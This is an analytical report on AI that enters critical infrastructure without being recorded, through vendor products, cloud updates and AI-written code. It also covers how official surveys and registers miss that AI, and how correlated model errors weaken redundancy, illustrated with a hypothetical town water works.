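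## How do vendors' products bring in AI that the buyer did not ask for?

Most suppliers of industrial control systems already offer AI in their products, according to *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing from an International Society of Automation working group that included Honeywell, Rockwell Automation and Schneider Electric. Many customers want the AI, but others get it with something they bought for a different reason, and their acceptance tests may not cover it. A product with a model inside may then stay at a plant for 15 years while its maker keeps changing the product.

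### A device with a model inside

Suppose the hill town's water works buys a packaged pumping station that has no flow meter. Software estimates the flow from the motor's power and the pressure on each side of the pump, and stops the pump if the estimated flow is too low. The software makes this estimate with a neural network, a model that learns from examples how inputs relate to an output, but the operator's screen shows the estimate only as a number labelled "flow".

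Emerson's *DeltaV Neural* (2024) describes what engineers call a virtual sensor, made for the company's DeltaV control system. It is a neural network that runs inside the plant's controller and estimates quantities that staff would otherwise measure in a laboratory or with an analyser. The catalogue page lists up to 20 inputs and two outputs, a current value and a predicted one. According to Emerson's *Monitor and Control Software* (2022), control strategies can use the estimate, so it can affect equipment without anyone reading it.

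An engineer has to train this network and load it into the controller, so somebody knows about it, and a plant can leave it out. Removing it later is harder if a control loop depends on its output. If another company engineered a packaged unit, the buyer may not know the network is there.

Before accepting the pumping station, the works might clamp a portable flow meter to the pipe and compare its readings with the model's estimates at four pumping rates, but this tests the model on a new pump. Six years later the model is the same, but the pump has worn and moves less water for the same power. The model now overestimates the flow, so the pump may keep running when it should stop. Emerson's blog, Emerson Automation Experts, stresses that such a model is only as good as its training data. A manufacturer that trained its model only on new pumps would have no data on worn ones.

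### An update to a product already approved

The alarm-ranking feature at the hill town's works came in an update to its SCADA software. When the works first accepted that software, a technician lowered the pressure and checked that an alarm appeared. The update put a model between the pressure reading and the screen. If the technician repeats the test, the alarm will probably appear again, because there are no other alarms to rank it against. The model might hide it only during a storm, when sixty alarms arrive together.

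CrowdStrike's Falcon, a security product for ordinary computers, has AI models that can block suspected attacks as well as report them. If a model mistook a plant's SCADA software for malware, it could shut down the operator's screen. New models arrive only with new versions of the program, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). A plant can therefore try a new model on an office computer before it reaches the control room. But the models ship with other program changes, so a plant that delays a new model also delays those changes.

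Emerson's *DeltaV Agent.Connect* describes an assistant that uses the company's manuals and support articles to answer questions. It only gives advice, and every answer cites an official Emerson source. Emerson has announced plans for future releases that can also reason about process data. A plant that approves the assistant for searching manuals may later find it commenting on the plant's own readings, which the original test didn't cover.

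### A model on the supplier's computers

The model behind Agent.Connect runs on Emerson's cloud. A supplier that hosts its model this way can replace it without installing anything at the plant, and one of the Australian interviewees complained about this.

Suppose an engineer accepts such an assistant after asking it 50 questions about fault codes and checking the answers. If the supplier replaces the model in March, she will be using a model she hasn't tested, even though no file or version number at the works has changed. The new model may well be better on average but still give a wrong answer to a question the old one got right. Citations help only if she opens and checks them, as the Farley test showed.

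The works could turn off a cloud assistant by blocking its internet connection, and the pumps would keep running. That is simpler than removing a virtual sensor from a control loop.

### Older machine learning and newer language models

Virtual sensors are an established technology. Emerson Automation Experts' 2010 blog post *Neural Network for Product Quality Estimation* notes that process industries had already used neural networks for many years. A virtual sensor takes a fixed set of measurements and returns a number, which engineers can compare with a laboratory sample. Models that detect equipment faults are similarly narrow, whereas a language model accepts any question and its answers can vary.

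The suppliers' working group wants a "bright line" between generative AI, which includes language models, and older machine learning. Its briefing rules out generative AI for autonomous control of high-consequence systems and requires a person to make the final decision. The group objects less to older machine learning because such systems can be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output.

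A deterministic model is easier to test, but it can still be wrong. The virtual flow sensor on the worn pump, for example, gives the same wrong number every time. The briefing also acknowledges that some machine-learning algorithms adjust themselves during use, so a test from last year may no longer apply. And the line does little about alarm ranking. A model that hides an alarm keeps the operator from making the final decision about it, even though the model doesn't operate any equipment.

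A more convincing idea in the briefing comes from older work on extremely high-impact digital systems, where engineers surrounded complex controllers with a simple logic device that they could test completely. The hard-wired pressure switch on the town's pump serves much the same purpose, whatever kind of model runs above it.

### What nuclear plants did not know they had bought

Nuclear plants had a similar problem with ordinary software. In a 2016 notice to the industry, *Embedded Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned that safety equipment might contain digital devices that the purchase documents didn't identify. It defined these devices as electronic components that are built into equipment to carry out a safety function and that need software, or firmware or programmable logic developed with software. Pumps, valve actuators, circuit breakers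 and time-delay relays could all contain them.

The notice added no new requirements, but the NRC urged plants to look for these devices early and to make vendors document them. Its main worry was common-cause failure. A nuclear plant has duplicate safety systems, and a hidden defect in a device used in both can disable them together. The NRC added that software may match its specification and still fail in a situation that nobody considered. Where testing can't rule out such defects, it suggested diversity, meaning different designs in the duplicate systems.

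One of its examples was Beaver Valley Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. If the plant loses normal power, emergency diesel generators start, and a device called a load sequencer connects pumps and other equipment to them in steps over a minute to avoid overloading them. According to the NRC's inspection report (1993), the plant replaced the sequencers' electromechanical timers with microprocessor-based ones in 1990 because the old ones didn't keep time consistently enough. The new timers passed their tests, but in 1992 three of the eight in each train turned out to have failed because a wiring arrangement recommended by the vendor had overheated a resistor. The plant changed the wiring, and the sequencers passed their tests again.

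On 4 November 1993, the sequencer in one train failed a routine test. Engineers replaced two suspect relays, and the sequencer passed the next day. On 6 November the other train's sequencer failed. This time, recording equipment showed that a neighbouring relay had produced a voltage spike of more than 1,100 volts when it switched off, which disrupted the timer's microprocessor and locked the sequencer.

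The sequencer failed intermittently, in about 35% of tests on the installed equipment, so a single test would probably miss the fault. The plant had qualified the timers for heat, humidity, radiation and earthquakes, but not for electrical interference. After the plant added diodes to suppress the spikes, the sequencer went through about 200 tests without failing. The diodes also slowed a relay by about 70 milliseconds instead of the 20 engineers had expected, and a pump started at the wrong step until they changed its circuit.

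The reactor was shut down when the failures came to light, and no accident had occurred, but the weakness had apparently existed since 1990. If an accident had coincided with a loss of normal power, emergency cooling might not have started automatically, and for some accidents the operators' manual actions might not have been enough.

The other example was Browns Ferry Unit 3 in Alabama. In August 2006 both pumps that circulate water through the reactor stopped because excessive traffic on a shared computer network had frozen their controllers. Operators shut the reactor down by hand, as their procedures required. The 2016 notice attributes the traffic to a probable fault in a PLC on the same network. But NRC's *Effects of Ethernet-Based, Non-Safety Related Controls on the Safe and Continued Operation* (2007) reports that the plant couldn't establish whether the PLC had caused the traffic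 or failed because of it, and that information from the PLC's vendor suggested the traffic had caused the failure. Only devices without a safety role stopped responding.

Beaver Valley's engineers chose microprocessor timers deliberately, and Browns Ferry had added its network and PLC as upgrades, so neither case involved a hidden device. Both cases support the warning about shared failures but are weak evidence for the warning about undeclared devices.

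The NRC's *Developing a Technical Basis for Embedded Digital Devices and Emerging Technologies* (2021) provides better evidence for that. In mid-2009 a programmable chip replaced the old timing chip inside an Allen-Bradley relay. The part number stayed the same, the manufacturer issued no bulletin, and no one could see the new chip without taking the relay apart. Nearly 700 of these relays went to 12 nuclear licensees for safety-related uses.

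In March 2015, after maintenance at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina, a circuit breaker for an emergency diesel generator wouldn't stay closed. Engineers tested all nine of the plant's relays on a bench, and every one switched on and off erratically. Relays with the old chip worked properly. As at Beaver Valley more than 20 years earlier, the cause was a voltage spike from a neighbouring relay. Brunswick had a procedure for checking samples of incoming parts for unauthorised digital devices, but it missed the ones in these relays.

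A supplier's disclosure can correct a buyer's mistake about what a device contains. Three Mile Island told the NRC in 2008 that its replacement reactor trip breakers were not a digital upgrade, then corrected this in 2009 after the supplier pointed out that they contained microcontrollers. Buyers who know that a device is digital may still not know what its software includes. At Sellafield, a British nuclear site, staff knew that some unreliable chart recorders were digital, but not that the firmware included a video game. Locking the game seemed to reduce the faults, but they never entirely stopped.

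### How far the comparison with AI holds

A supplier can add a model to a product without announcing it, just as the relay's maker changed its chip, and a buyer who relies on the product's name and old test results would miss either change. Duplication is also a danger with models, because if the hill town fits the same virtual flow sensor to both pumps, both may run with too little water for the same reason. The NRC's point that software can meet its specification and still fail in a situation nobody considered also applies to the worn pump.

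The comparison is weaker for finding and testing the hidden component. An inspector can open a relay and see the chip, which stays the same until somebody replaces or reprograms it. But opening an operator's panel doesn't reveal whether its software includes a model, and a cloud model can change after the inspection. Embedded digital devices are also typically simple, with few inputs, so engineers can test them fairly thoroughly, but they can't test a language model on every question an operator might ask.

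Diversity may also be harder to achieve. A plant can buy timers with different designs, but assistants from two vendors may use the same language model, and the buyer may have no way to tell.

The Beaver Valley and Brunswick failures were also electrical, so they are little help in estimating how often an AI feature would make a bad judgement. The NRC was concerned with devices that carry out safety functions, whereas Agent.Connect only answers questions. The nuclear cases are good evidence that an undeclared change can get past careful buyers, but they are not evidence that hidden AI is as dangerous as a faulty timer in an emergency system.

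### One update that reached thousands of organisations

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its Falcon software. *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike’s Update* (Cho, Humphreys and colleagues, 2024) cites a Microsoft estimate that about 8.5 million of them crashed, less than 1% of all Windows devices. The crashes affected transport, health care, government and emergency services. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled more than 5,500 flights. The Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* adds that some emergency call centres couldn't function, although the effects were sporadic and didn't reach every company or location.

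AI did not cause the outage. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file made Falcon check 21 inputs when only 20 were supplied. Falcon tried to read the missing input from memory past the end of the list, which crashed Windows. Earlier tests and updates had accepted any value for the 21st input, so Falcon had never had to read it. CrowdStrike describes this kind of file as "separate and distinct" from Falcon's AI. The company has an interest in protecting its AI's reputation, but reading past the end of a list is an ordinary programming error.

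CrowdStrike customers who had chosen to stay a version or two behind could still receive the faulty file, because their choice applied only to new versions of the program. CrowdStrike released those versions, which included the AI models, in stages, but it did not do the same for the file. In this product, customers therefore had more control over the AI than over an ordinary data file. CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages too, and lets customers decide when and where to install them.

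*Lessons Learned for Responsible Use of Cloud in the Cirrus Project* (Stolworthy, Morgan and Stewart, 2024) reports that the CrowdStrike update had no physical impact on electric utilities and that few had problems with their office computers. A blogger on Energy Central credits US grid security rules, which he reads as requiring utilities to test such updates before installing them. He may be right, but waiting two hours to download the update would have been enough without any test, because CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes.

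A supplier could distribute a bad AI model just as widely, but waiting two hours would help only if someone noticed the problem in that time. People notice crashed computers within minutes. But if an update made a model give low-pressure alarms slightly too little priority, every screen would keep working, and checking for crashes during a staged release would not catch the error. The supplier might learn of it only after an operator asked why an alarm hadn't appeared.

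## What do official counts of AI adoption record, and what do they miss?

Governments mostly count AI adoption by asking organisations whether they use it. Respondents can report only the AI they know about and consider their organisation to be using. A model that arrived in a software update may meet neither condition. Governments also keep lists of AI systems and of important infrastructure, but each list has a narrower purpose than counting the AI that could affect equipment such as a pump.

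### The American survey

The U.S. Census Bureau sends its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. The main AI question is whether a business used AI "in any of its business functions" during a recent two-week period. Businesses can answer yes, no or "do not know".

Until November 2025, the survey question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services". Under that wording, 10% of businesses reported using AI in September 2025, according to Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports a figure of about 18% at the end of the year, after the wording changed. Most of that increase must come from the new wording, since few businesses could have taken up AI in so short a time. In manufacturing, the rate rose 7.5 percentage points, from a little under 5% to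 about 12%.

The new question is better at identifying companies that use AI at all, but worse at identifying those whose operations are exposed to it. A water company whose billing department uses a chatbot now counts as an AI user, the same as one that lets a model adjust its pumps.

Suppose the hill town's water works were a private company in the sample, and all four indirect routes had reached it in the past year. When the manager gets the form in October, she ticks "no" in good faith. She knows that a contractor rewrote the pump routine in the spring, but not that a chatbot wrote it, and nobody has worked on it in the last two weeks anyway. She hasn't heard about the night operator's chatbot, and the consultant's report looked like any other. She may have read the release notes for the SCADA update, but she thinks of that software as a way to watch the pumps.

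Between November 2025 and February 2026, the bureau added more detailed questions. One is whether AI performed operations that existing software or equipment used to perform, as a virtual sensor would if it replaced a flow meter. Another is whether the business used vendors or consultants to install AI. But the form skips both questions for businesses that report no AI in any of 15 listed functions, so the manager at the hill town would not see them.

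The survey also covers infrastructure incompletely. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), it excludes railroads and public administration, so a water department run by a town government may not be eligible. A company that operates in more than one sector counts towards the national total but not towards any sector's figure, so the utilities figure omits an electricity company that also owns a construction business.

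Participation in the survey is voluntary. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 businesses answered while the extra questions were being asked, a response rate of around 10%. The bureau adjusts for differences in response by state, sector and size, but it can't adjust for managers who ignore the survey because they think AI is irrelevant to them.

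The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the national rate of AI use among businesses was 19.8% in the period ending 3 May 2026. The rate was 39.7% in the information sector and about 14% in retail. The paper gives no figure for utilities.

### A third of European utilities

EU countries ask businesses a common set of questions each year, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1310* (2025) sets out what the 2026 survey must cover. The Irish version, the Central Statistics Office's *Survey on ICT Usage and E-commerce in Enterprises 2026* (2026), includes the question "Does your enterprise use any of the following AI technologies?" and lists eight, including machine learning for data analysis and AI that generates text or programming code.

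This question has no "don't know" option. A manager who isn't sure has to guess or tick "None of the above", which hides every later question about AI.

The Irish form treats embedded AI inconsistently. Its definition of AI includes systems "embedded in devices", such as warehouse robots, so a pumping station with a virtual flow sensor could count if the manager knew about the sensor. But when businesses answer a separate question about paid cloud services, they must "not consider AI features if they are embedded in other software". An AI assistant inside a cloud-based maintenance system might therefore count under one question but not the other.

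The EU regulation requires countries to ask businesses how they acquired their AI, but asking what they use it for is optional. In a country that skips the optional question, officials could learn that a utility bought closed-source AI software but not whether it runs in the control room or the accounting department.

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 34% of electricity and utilities companies used AI in 2025, compared with 20% of all businesses, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* put the 2021 share at 9% for companies supplying electricity, gas, steam, air conditioning and water. The two groups may not match exactly, but differences in classification are unlikely to explain such a large rise.

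The 34% figure doesn't measure how many of these companies use AI anywhere near their equipment. The survey also excludes businesses with fewer than 10 employees, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025), and a works like the hill town's could easily be that small.

The European figures count some of the AI that reaches utilities under another sector. About 40% of professional and scientific firms used AI in 2025, and this sector includes the engineers and consultants who write utilities' reports. If a consultant drafts the hill town's demand forecast with a language model, the figures count her firm as an AI user but not the water works, and no statistic links the firm's AI use to the water works.

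### How one economy can be at 18% and 78%

Allen compares three American surveys from the end of 2025. In the Census Bureau's survey, 18% of businesses used AI. In a survey of individuals, 41% of the workforce used generative AI at work. In a survey of executives, 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

Much of the difference probably comes from whether the figures count employers or their employees. Suppose one water utility has 900 employees, nine others have ten each, and only the large one uses AI. Then 10% of the utilities have adopted AI, but 91% of the employees (900 of 990) work for an adopter. Both figures are correct, but neither is much use for judging the risk to the water supply. Weighting each utility by the number of people who drink its water would make more sense for that purpose.

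Allen doubts that shadow AI still explains much of the gap between surveys of workers and surveys of firms, because executives now report high adoption. That is reasonable for the economy as a whole but less convincing for a small utility, since the executives' figure depends heavily on large employers.

In late 2025, about 10% or 11% of respondents to the Census Bureau's survey answered "do not know". Allen calls this knowledge gap meaningful but doesn't think it is the main reason the surveys differ. But for a utility with old controllers and a dozen software suppliers, "do not know" may be the most accurate answer. A rise in the share of respondents who choose it would be worth watching.

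### An inventory of the regulator's own tools

US federal agencies publish lists of their AI uses. The list in the NRC's *How We Are Using AI* covers current and planned uses that are "non-classified, non-sensitive, and non-research". In January 2026 it had four entries. The agency was using two of them, a tool that retrieves and generates text for licensing and oversight and Microsoft's Copilot for routine office work. The other two, which give staff access to several companies' models, were in development or testing.

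All four are tools for the regulator's own staff. The list doesn't cover AI at American nuclear reactors, most of which have reportedly agreed to use it.

The inventory does cover part of one indirect route, since NRC staff may use AI to prepare decisions that affect how plants run. But the entries describe general purposes, so someone at a nuclear plant can learn that NRC reviewers have an AI tool, but not whether anyone used it on the plant's application.

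An agency that runs infrastructure itself, such as federal dams, could list AI that affects equipment. But the word "non-sensitive" might exclude the uses that matter most. Excluding them would be reasonable, because a public list of the models that control a dam's gates would help an attacker.

### Europe's register, from December 2027

The EU's AI Act comes closer to a register of AI in infrastructure. As adopted in 2024, it classes AI systems as high-risk if they are "intended to be used as safety components" in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, but this list does not include railways.

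Most kinds of high-risk system on the same list go into an EU-wide database, but under Article 49 those for critical infrastructure "shall be registered at national level". Anyone who wanted an EU total would have to collect figures from 27 countries, and the article doesn't require those countries to publish their entries.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and other stand-alone systems, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, while the registration article is in section 5. But that article applies only to high-risk systems, which section 1 defines, so the duty to register should in practice start in December 2027 too. Until then, an empty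 national register would not show how much AI a country's utilities use.

Even after that date, much will depend on how the words "intended" and "safety component" are interpreted. The Act's preamble gives systems for monitoring water pressure as an example of a safety component, and excludes components meant only for cybersecurity. The alarm-ranking model at the hill town's works might qualify, because it determines whether an operator sees a low-pressure alarm. Its supplier might reply that the model is only a convenience feature and that the pressure switch protects the main. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The final version may settle such cases.

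The pump-alternation routine would not appear in the register even if the routine included the low-pressure cutoff. Although the chatbot wrote it, the routine is ordinary code that compares numbers and switches a motor, not an AI system. The night operator's chatbot is an AI system, but its maker doesn't offer it as a safety component for water works.

Older systems are another gap. The 2024 text generally exempted high-risk systems already in use when the rules started, unless somebody later changed their design significantly. Because operational technology stays in service so long, a model installed shortly before the deadline could run unregistered until about 2040.

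### Australia's register of assets

Under Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, the government keeps a confidential register of important assets. The people responsible for an asset have to report details including its location, the area it serves, who owns and operates it, and how they hold certain data, but not what AI it uses. A water utility comes under the Act only if it serves at least 100,000 water or sewerage connections, so the hill town's works wouldn't be on the register.

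The register was designed to show who controls an asset. It may occasionally offer a clue about AI, for instance if an outside company holds the plant's operating data, but that doesn't show whether the company's software contains a model.

Other duties in the same Act could produce better records. *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a factsheet from Australia's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre, explains that operators must maintain a risk management programme that covers cyber hazards and have a process for reducing supply-chain hazards. They must also report significant cyber incidents, "including those by or involving AI".

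Operators have broad discretion over how they manage these hazards, and the factsheet only encourages them to use risk frameworks made for AI. Two operators could both comply even if one asks every supplier about AI and the other never raises it. The reporting duty also probably wouldn't cover a worker who lowers a pressure cutoff on a chatbot's advice, because she has permission to change the setting and nobody has attacked or broken into anything.

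### The four routes against the four records

The table shows how much of each indirect route an outsider could learn from these records.

| Indirect route | Business surveys | NRC's AI inventory | EU AI Act registration | Australia's asset register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written code | **Partly captured:** may count a utility whose own staff generate code, but not code from suppliers | **Missed:** lists the regulator's tools, not plants' software | **Missed:** finished code is not an AI system | **Missed:** doesn't cover how anyone wrote the software |
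| Staff advice from chatbots | **Partly captured:** depends on what the respondent knows | **Missed:** doesn't cover plant staff | **Missed:** a general chatbot is not intended as a safety component | **Missed:** doesn't cover how staff work |
| AI-generated analysis | **Partly captured:** counts a consultant's AI under the consultant's sector | **Partly captured:** lists the regulator's tools, but not the documents they helped to write | **Missed:** a report is not a safety component | **Missed:** doesn't cover how anyone prepared a decision |
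| Embedded AI | **Partly captured:** counts if the buyer knows about it | **Missed:** doesn't cover products at plants | **Partly captured:** safety components only, from December 2027 | **Missed:** may show who holds data, but not what a product contains |

No record fully captures any route. Business surveys come closest because their questions are broad, but that breadth means they can't distinguish a chatbot in the billing office from a model in a control loop. The EU register will be the only one of the four records aimed at AI that could affect safety, but it will cover only one route.

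### Do the counts "never" see indirect AI?

Official statistics cover some of the AI that arrives informally, because some surveys include direct questions about it.

The extra American questions include one on whether a business's employees used AI for work tasks, such as coding, writing emails or summarising documents. Businesses get this question even if they have just reported no AI in any business function. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, while workers used it for tasks in 23%. So in at least 5% of all firms, workers used AI although the firm reported no use in any business function. The true share is higher, because some firms had adopted AI without their workers using it for tasks. But part of the difference may be due to timing if the 18% comes from the main question, which covers two weeks rather than six months.

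That survey still relies on what managers know. For *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (2026), Arntz, Baum and colleagues instead surveyed nearly 10,000 employees in Germany in 2024, independently of their employers. They found that 64% used AI tools at work, but only about a third of these users said their employer had introduced the tool they used most. Roughly 40% of all employees therefore mainly used AI that had not come from their employer. German surveys of firms, by comparison, had found AI in between a tenth and a quarter of establishments.

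The German figures do not measure shadow AI, because an employee can choose a tool herself and still have permission to use it. The survey's definition of AI was also broad, and only 20% of employees used such tools frequently. But the study shows that informal use can be measured by asking users. A similar survey of control-room operators and maintenance technicians would fill much of the gap that the Australian interviews left.

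In *Have your say*, Australia's science agency, CSIRO, invites people in water, health, energy, communications, transport and banking to take part in a national survey that covers both existing AI deployments and "how common 'shadow AI' is". It seems to be the first count to cover both in critical infrastructure, though no results appear to be public yet. CSIRO is seeking senior leaders and decision-makers, so the survey, like the earlier interviews, will miss informal use they don't know about.

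Asking utilities better questions won't help count AI-written firmware, because utilities rarely know how the firmware they buy was written. The commercial surveys of embedded developers covered people who might know, but didn't trace the code to the plants that run it.

### Two hundred invented water utilities

In a hypothetical group of 200 water utilities, 20 tell a survey that they have deployed AI, 120 use controllers with AI-written firmware, and 150 have staff who consult chatbots. A count of deployments would include only 20 utilities, although at least 150 have some contact with AI. The number of dangerous cases could be far from either figure.

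If these three things are independent, 9% of the utilities (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.25), or 18, have none of them. The other 182 have some contact with AI, about nine times as many as the survey found.

The three groups are unlikely to be independent, because a large utility is probably more likely to be in all of them. But however much they overlap, the survey's figure of 20 misses at least 130 utilities. The total with AI of any kind ranges from 150, if every one of them is among the 150 whose staff use chatbots, to all 200, if the groups overlap as little as possible.

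But 182 is a poor measure of danger. It includes utilities where the only AI is a chatbot that edits the newsletter, and others where AI-written firmware runs a pump that also has a hard-wired pressure switch. If one in twenty of the 182 had no independent check before AI output affects control, about nine could fairly be called seriously exposed, and even those might never have a failure.

The "one in twenty" is the least certain number in the example, since nobody has measured it at real utilities. The number of seriously exposed utilities would be about two at one in a hundred and about 36 at one in five. A better count of AI users would not narrow that range, because the missing information is about checks.

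The difference matters to a regulator with a limited number of inspectors. If the missing checks are spread evenly, inspectors who visit only the 20 utilities that reported AI would find about one of the nine serious cases. If they visit all 182, they would find all nine, but they would find no such problem on 173 of those visits. The regulator would do better to ask all 200 utilities which of their protective functions depend on software alone. A manager can answer that without knowing who or what wrote the software.

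## Does unrecorded AI make infrastructure more dangerous?

The worry about unrecorded AI comes down to an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI output reaches critical systems without anyone recording it.
2. Some of that output is wrong, or someone has tampered with it.
3. Some of the errors get past the checks.
4. Many sites use the same few tools, so one error can appear at several of them.
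5. Serious risk can therefore exist while recorded adoption is low.

The conclusion is only that serious risk can exist. Showing that infrastructure has become more dangerous would also require evidence that AI output is worse than the work it replaced, that people are worse at catching its errors, or that its errors are more likely to occur in several places at once. The last possibility has the best evidence.

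### Wrong programs that pass their tests

There is good evidence that AI output enters firmware and office work unrecorded, but hardly any about whether it reaches safety functions. Some of the output is wrong. Even GPT-5.5 got about one PLC program in six wrong on its first attempt. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) examined 86,726 faulty programs from seven models and found that even the largest models often made simple mistakes. But all of those programs either failed to compile or crashed, and engineers usually notice such faults before they put a program into operation.

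Errors that testing can miss are more worrying. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people separately wrote the same missile-defence program from one specification. This time coding agents wrote it, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a screen of 200 random test cases. When those 48 programs were run on a million cases, 21 failed at least once, most of them between 100 and 1,000 times. A program that fails 400 cases in a million has only about an 8% chance of failing any of 200 random ones, so the screen would usually miss it.

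A good tester would choose awkward cases instead of random ones, but she can only choose cases she thinks of. Human-written programs also passed the same screen in 1986 with faults still in them. The experiment therefore supports the premise that some errors get past checks, but it doesn't show that AI's errors do so more often than people's.

A faulty program also has to get past any hard-wired protection before it can damage equipment, but nobody seems to have measured how many plants lack such protection. The Australian interviews found no major incident.

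### Two pumps and one mistake

Shared errors matter most where a plant relies on duplicate equipment. Suppose each of the hill town's two booster pumps has its own controller, and each controller fails to start its pump when needed with probability *p* = 0.01. If the failures are independent, the probability that both pumps fail to start is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to allow for shared causes. It assumes that a share β of each controller's failures comes from a cause that disables both controllers at once, while the rest are independent. The probability that both fail is then approximately

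((1 − β)*p*)² + β*p*

The first term covers two separate failures that happen to coincide, and the second covers a single cause that stops both pumps. The values below are illustrative because nobody has measured β for AI-written control code.

| β | Both fail, if *p* = 0.01 | Both fail, if *p* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.000011 |
| 0.05 | 0.00059 | 0.000051 |
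| 0.20 | 0.0021 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

With *p* = 0.01, a β of 0.05 makes a double failure about six times as likely as when β is zero. A β of that size also limits the benefit of better controllers. If each controller becomes ten times as reliable, a double failure becomes 100 times rarer when β is zero, but only about 12 times rarer when β is 0.05. So AI could improve every program at the works and still leave the town more dependent on whatever the programs have in common.

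The missing record can itself cause harm. Suppose a different contractor programmed each of the two controllers, so the town's engineer assumes they will fail independently. If both contractors used the same chatbot and the true β is 0.05, she has underestimated the chance of a double failure by a factor of about six. This can happen even if the chatbot's code is no worse than a person's. If she had known that both contractors used it, she might have asked for a different design or a hard-wired backup.

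The model is a simplification, because two controllers with the same software fault fail together only if both encounter the conditions that trigger it. Two pumps on the same main often face the same conditions, but two water works in different valleys may not.

### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

The evidence suggests that using different chatbots would help the contractors less than one might hope, because different models tend to make related mistakes.

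In the missile-defence experiment, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs that came from different coding tools, 87 failed on exactly the same cases. So did 34 of the 52 pairs from the same tool. Changing the programming language didn't prevent such matches either.

Most of the overlap came from one geometrical mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points lie almost in a line, a much smaller circle can contain them. The mistake looks like correct geometry, and models from several companies made it.

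Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. But more than half of the original average came from one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. The other two programs in a trio can outvote a program like that, but if two of the three make the same mistake, the vote produces the wrong result.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the share fell below 30%. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or prompt wording. The researchers left out problems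 that nearly every model solved or nearly every model failed, so the figures may not apply to very simple routines.

Separate programs can fail on the same inputs even if nobody copied anything. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) explains this with an older theory that some inputs are difficult for everyone. Suppose programs never fail on 98% of inputs but have a 50% chance of failing on each of the other 2%. Each program then fails on 1% of inputs. If these failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.01% of inputs, but they fail together on 0.5% (2% × 50% × 50%), 50 times as often.

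The same theory applies to human programmers, and the programs from 1986 also shared failures, so β was never zero. The evidence doesn't establish that AI has raised it for a typical pair of programs. Almeida and colleagues compared AI-written programs with human-written ones from before LLMs, but only on three small mathematical tasks. They found that combining different programs can improve reliability, though correlated failures remain.

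AI probably has a bigger effect on how far a mistake spreads. If a contractor misunderstands what a reset button does, she repeats the mistake for her own customers, but the same mistake in a popular model's answers can reach the customers of every contractor who uses that model.

Programs with different bugs can still fail together, because the same input can trigger both bugs. If a sudden pressure drop makes one controller crash and the other miscalculate, the town loses both pumps. Shared failures are therefore compatible with research that finds differences between models' bugs. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that different models, and even different sizes of one model, tend to produce distinct types of bug on the same task. *Unreliable in Practice?* also found that error types varied strongly between models. When Nogueira and colleagues read the code, they found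 that seemingly different failures often had the same root cause.

Models may share mistakes partly because they learned from the same public code. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) found that 44% of the bugs seven models produced were identical to bugs people had written earlier. Those models are old now, and the researchers deliberately chose bug-prone code.

Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. When more accurate models were wrong, they agreed more often. A model grading others accepted wrong answers that matched its own, which is a problem for anyone who uses one model to check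 another.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that whether models seem to agree too much can depend heavily on the baseline a researcher chooses. Random guessing is a questionable baseline, since one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others. This is a serious objection to the claim that AI companies are all building the same thing. It matters less to the hill town, which loses its water if both controllers fail, whether because of shared training or because the problem was difficult.

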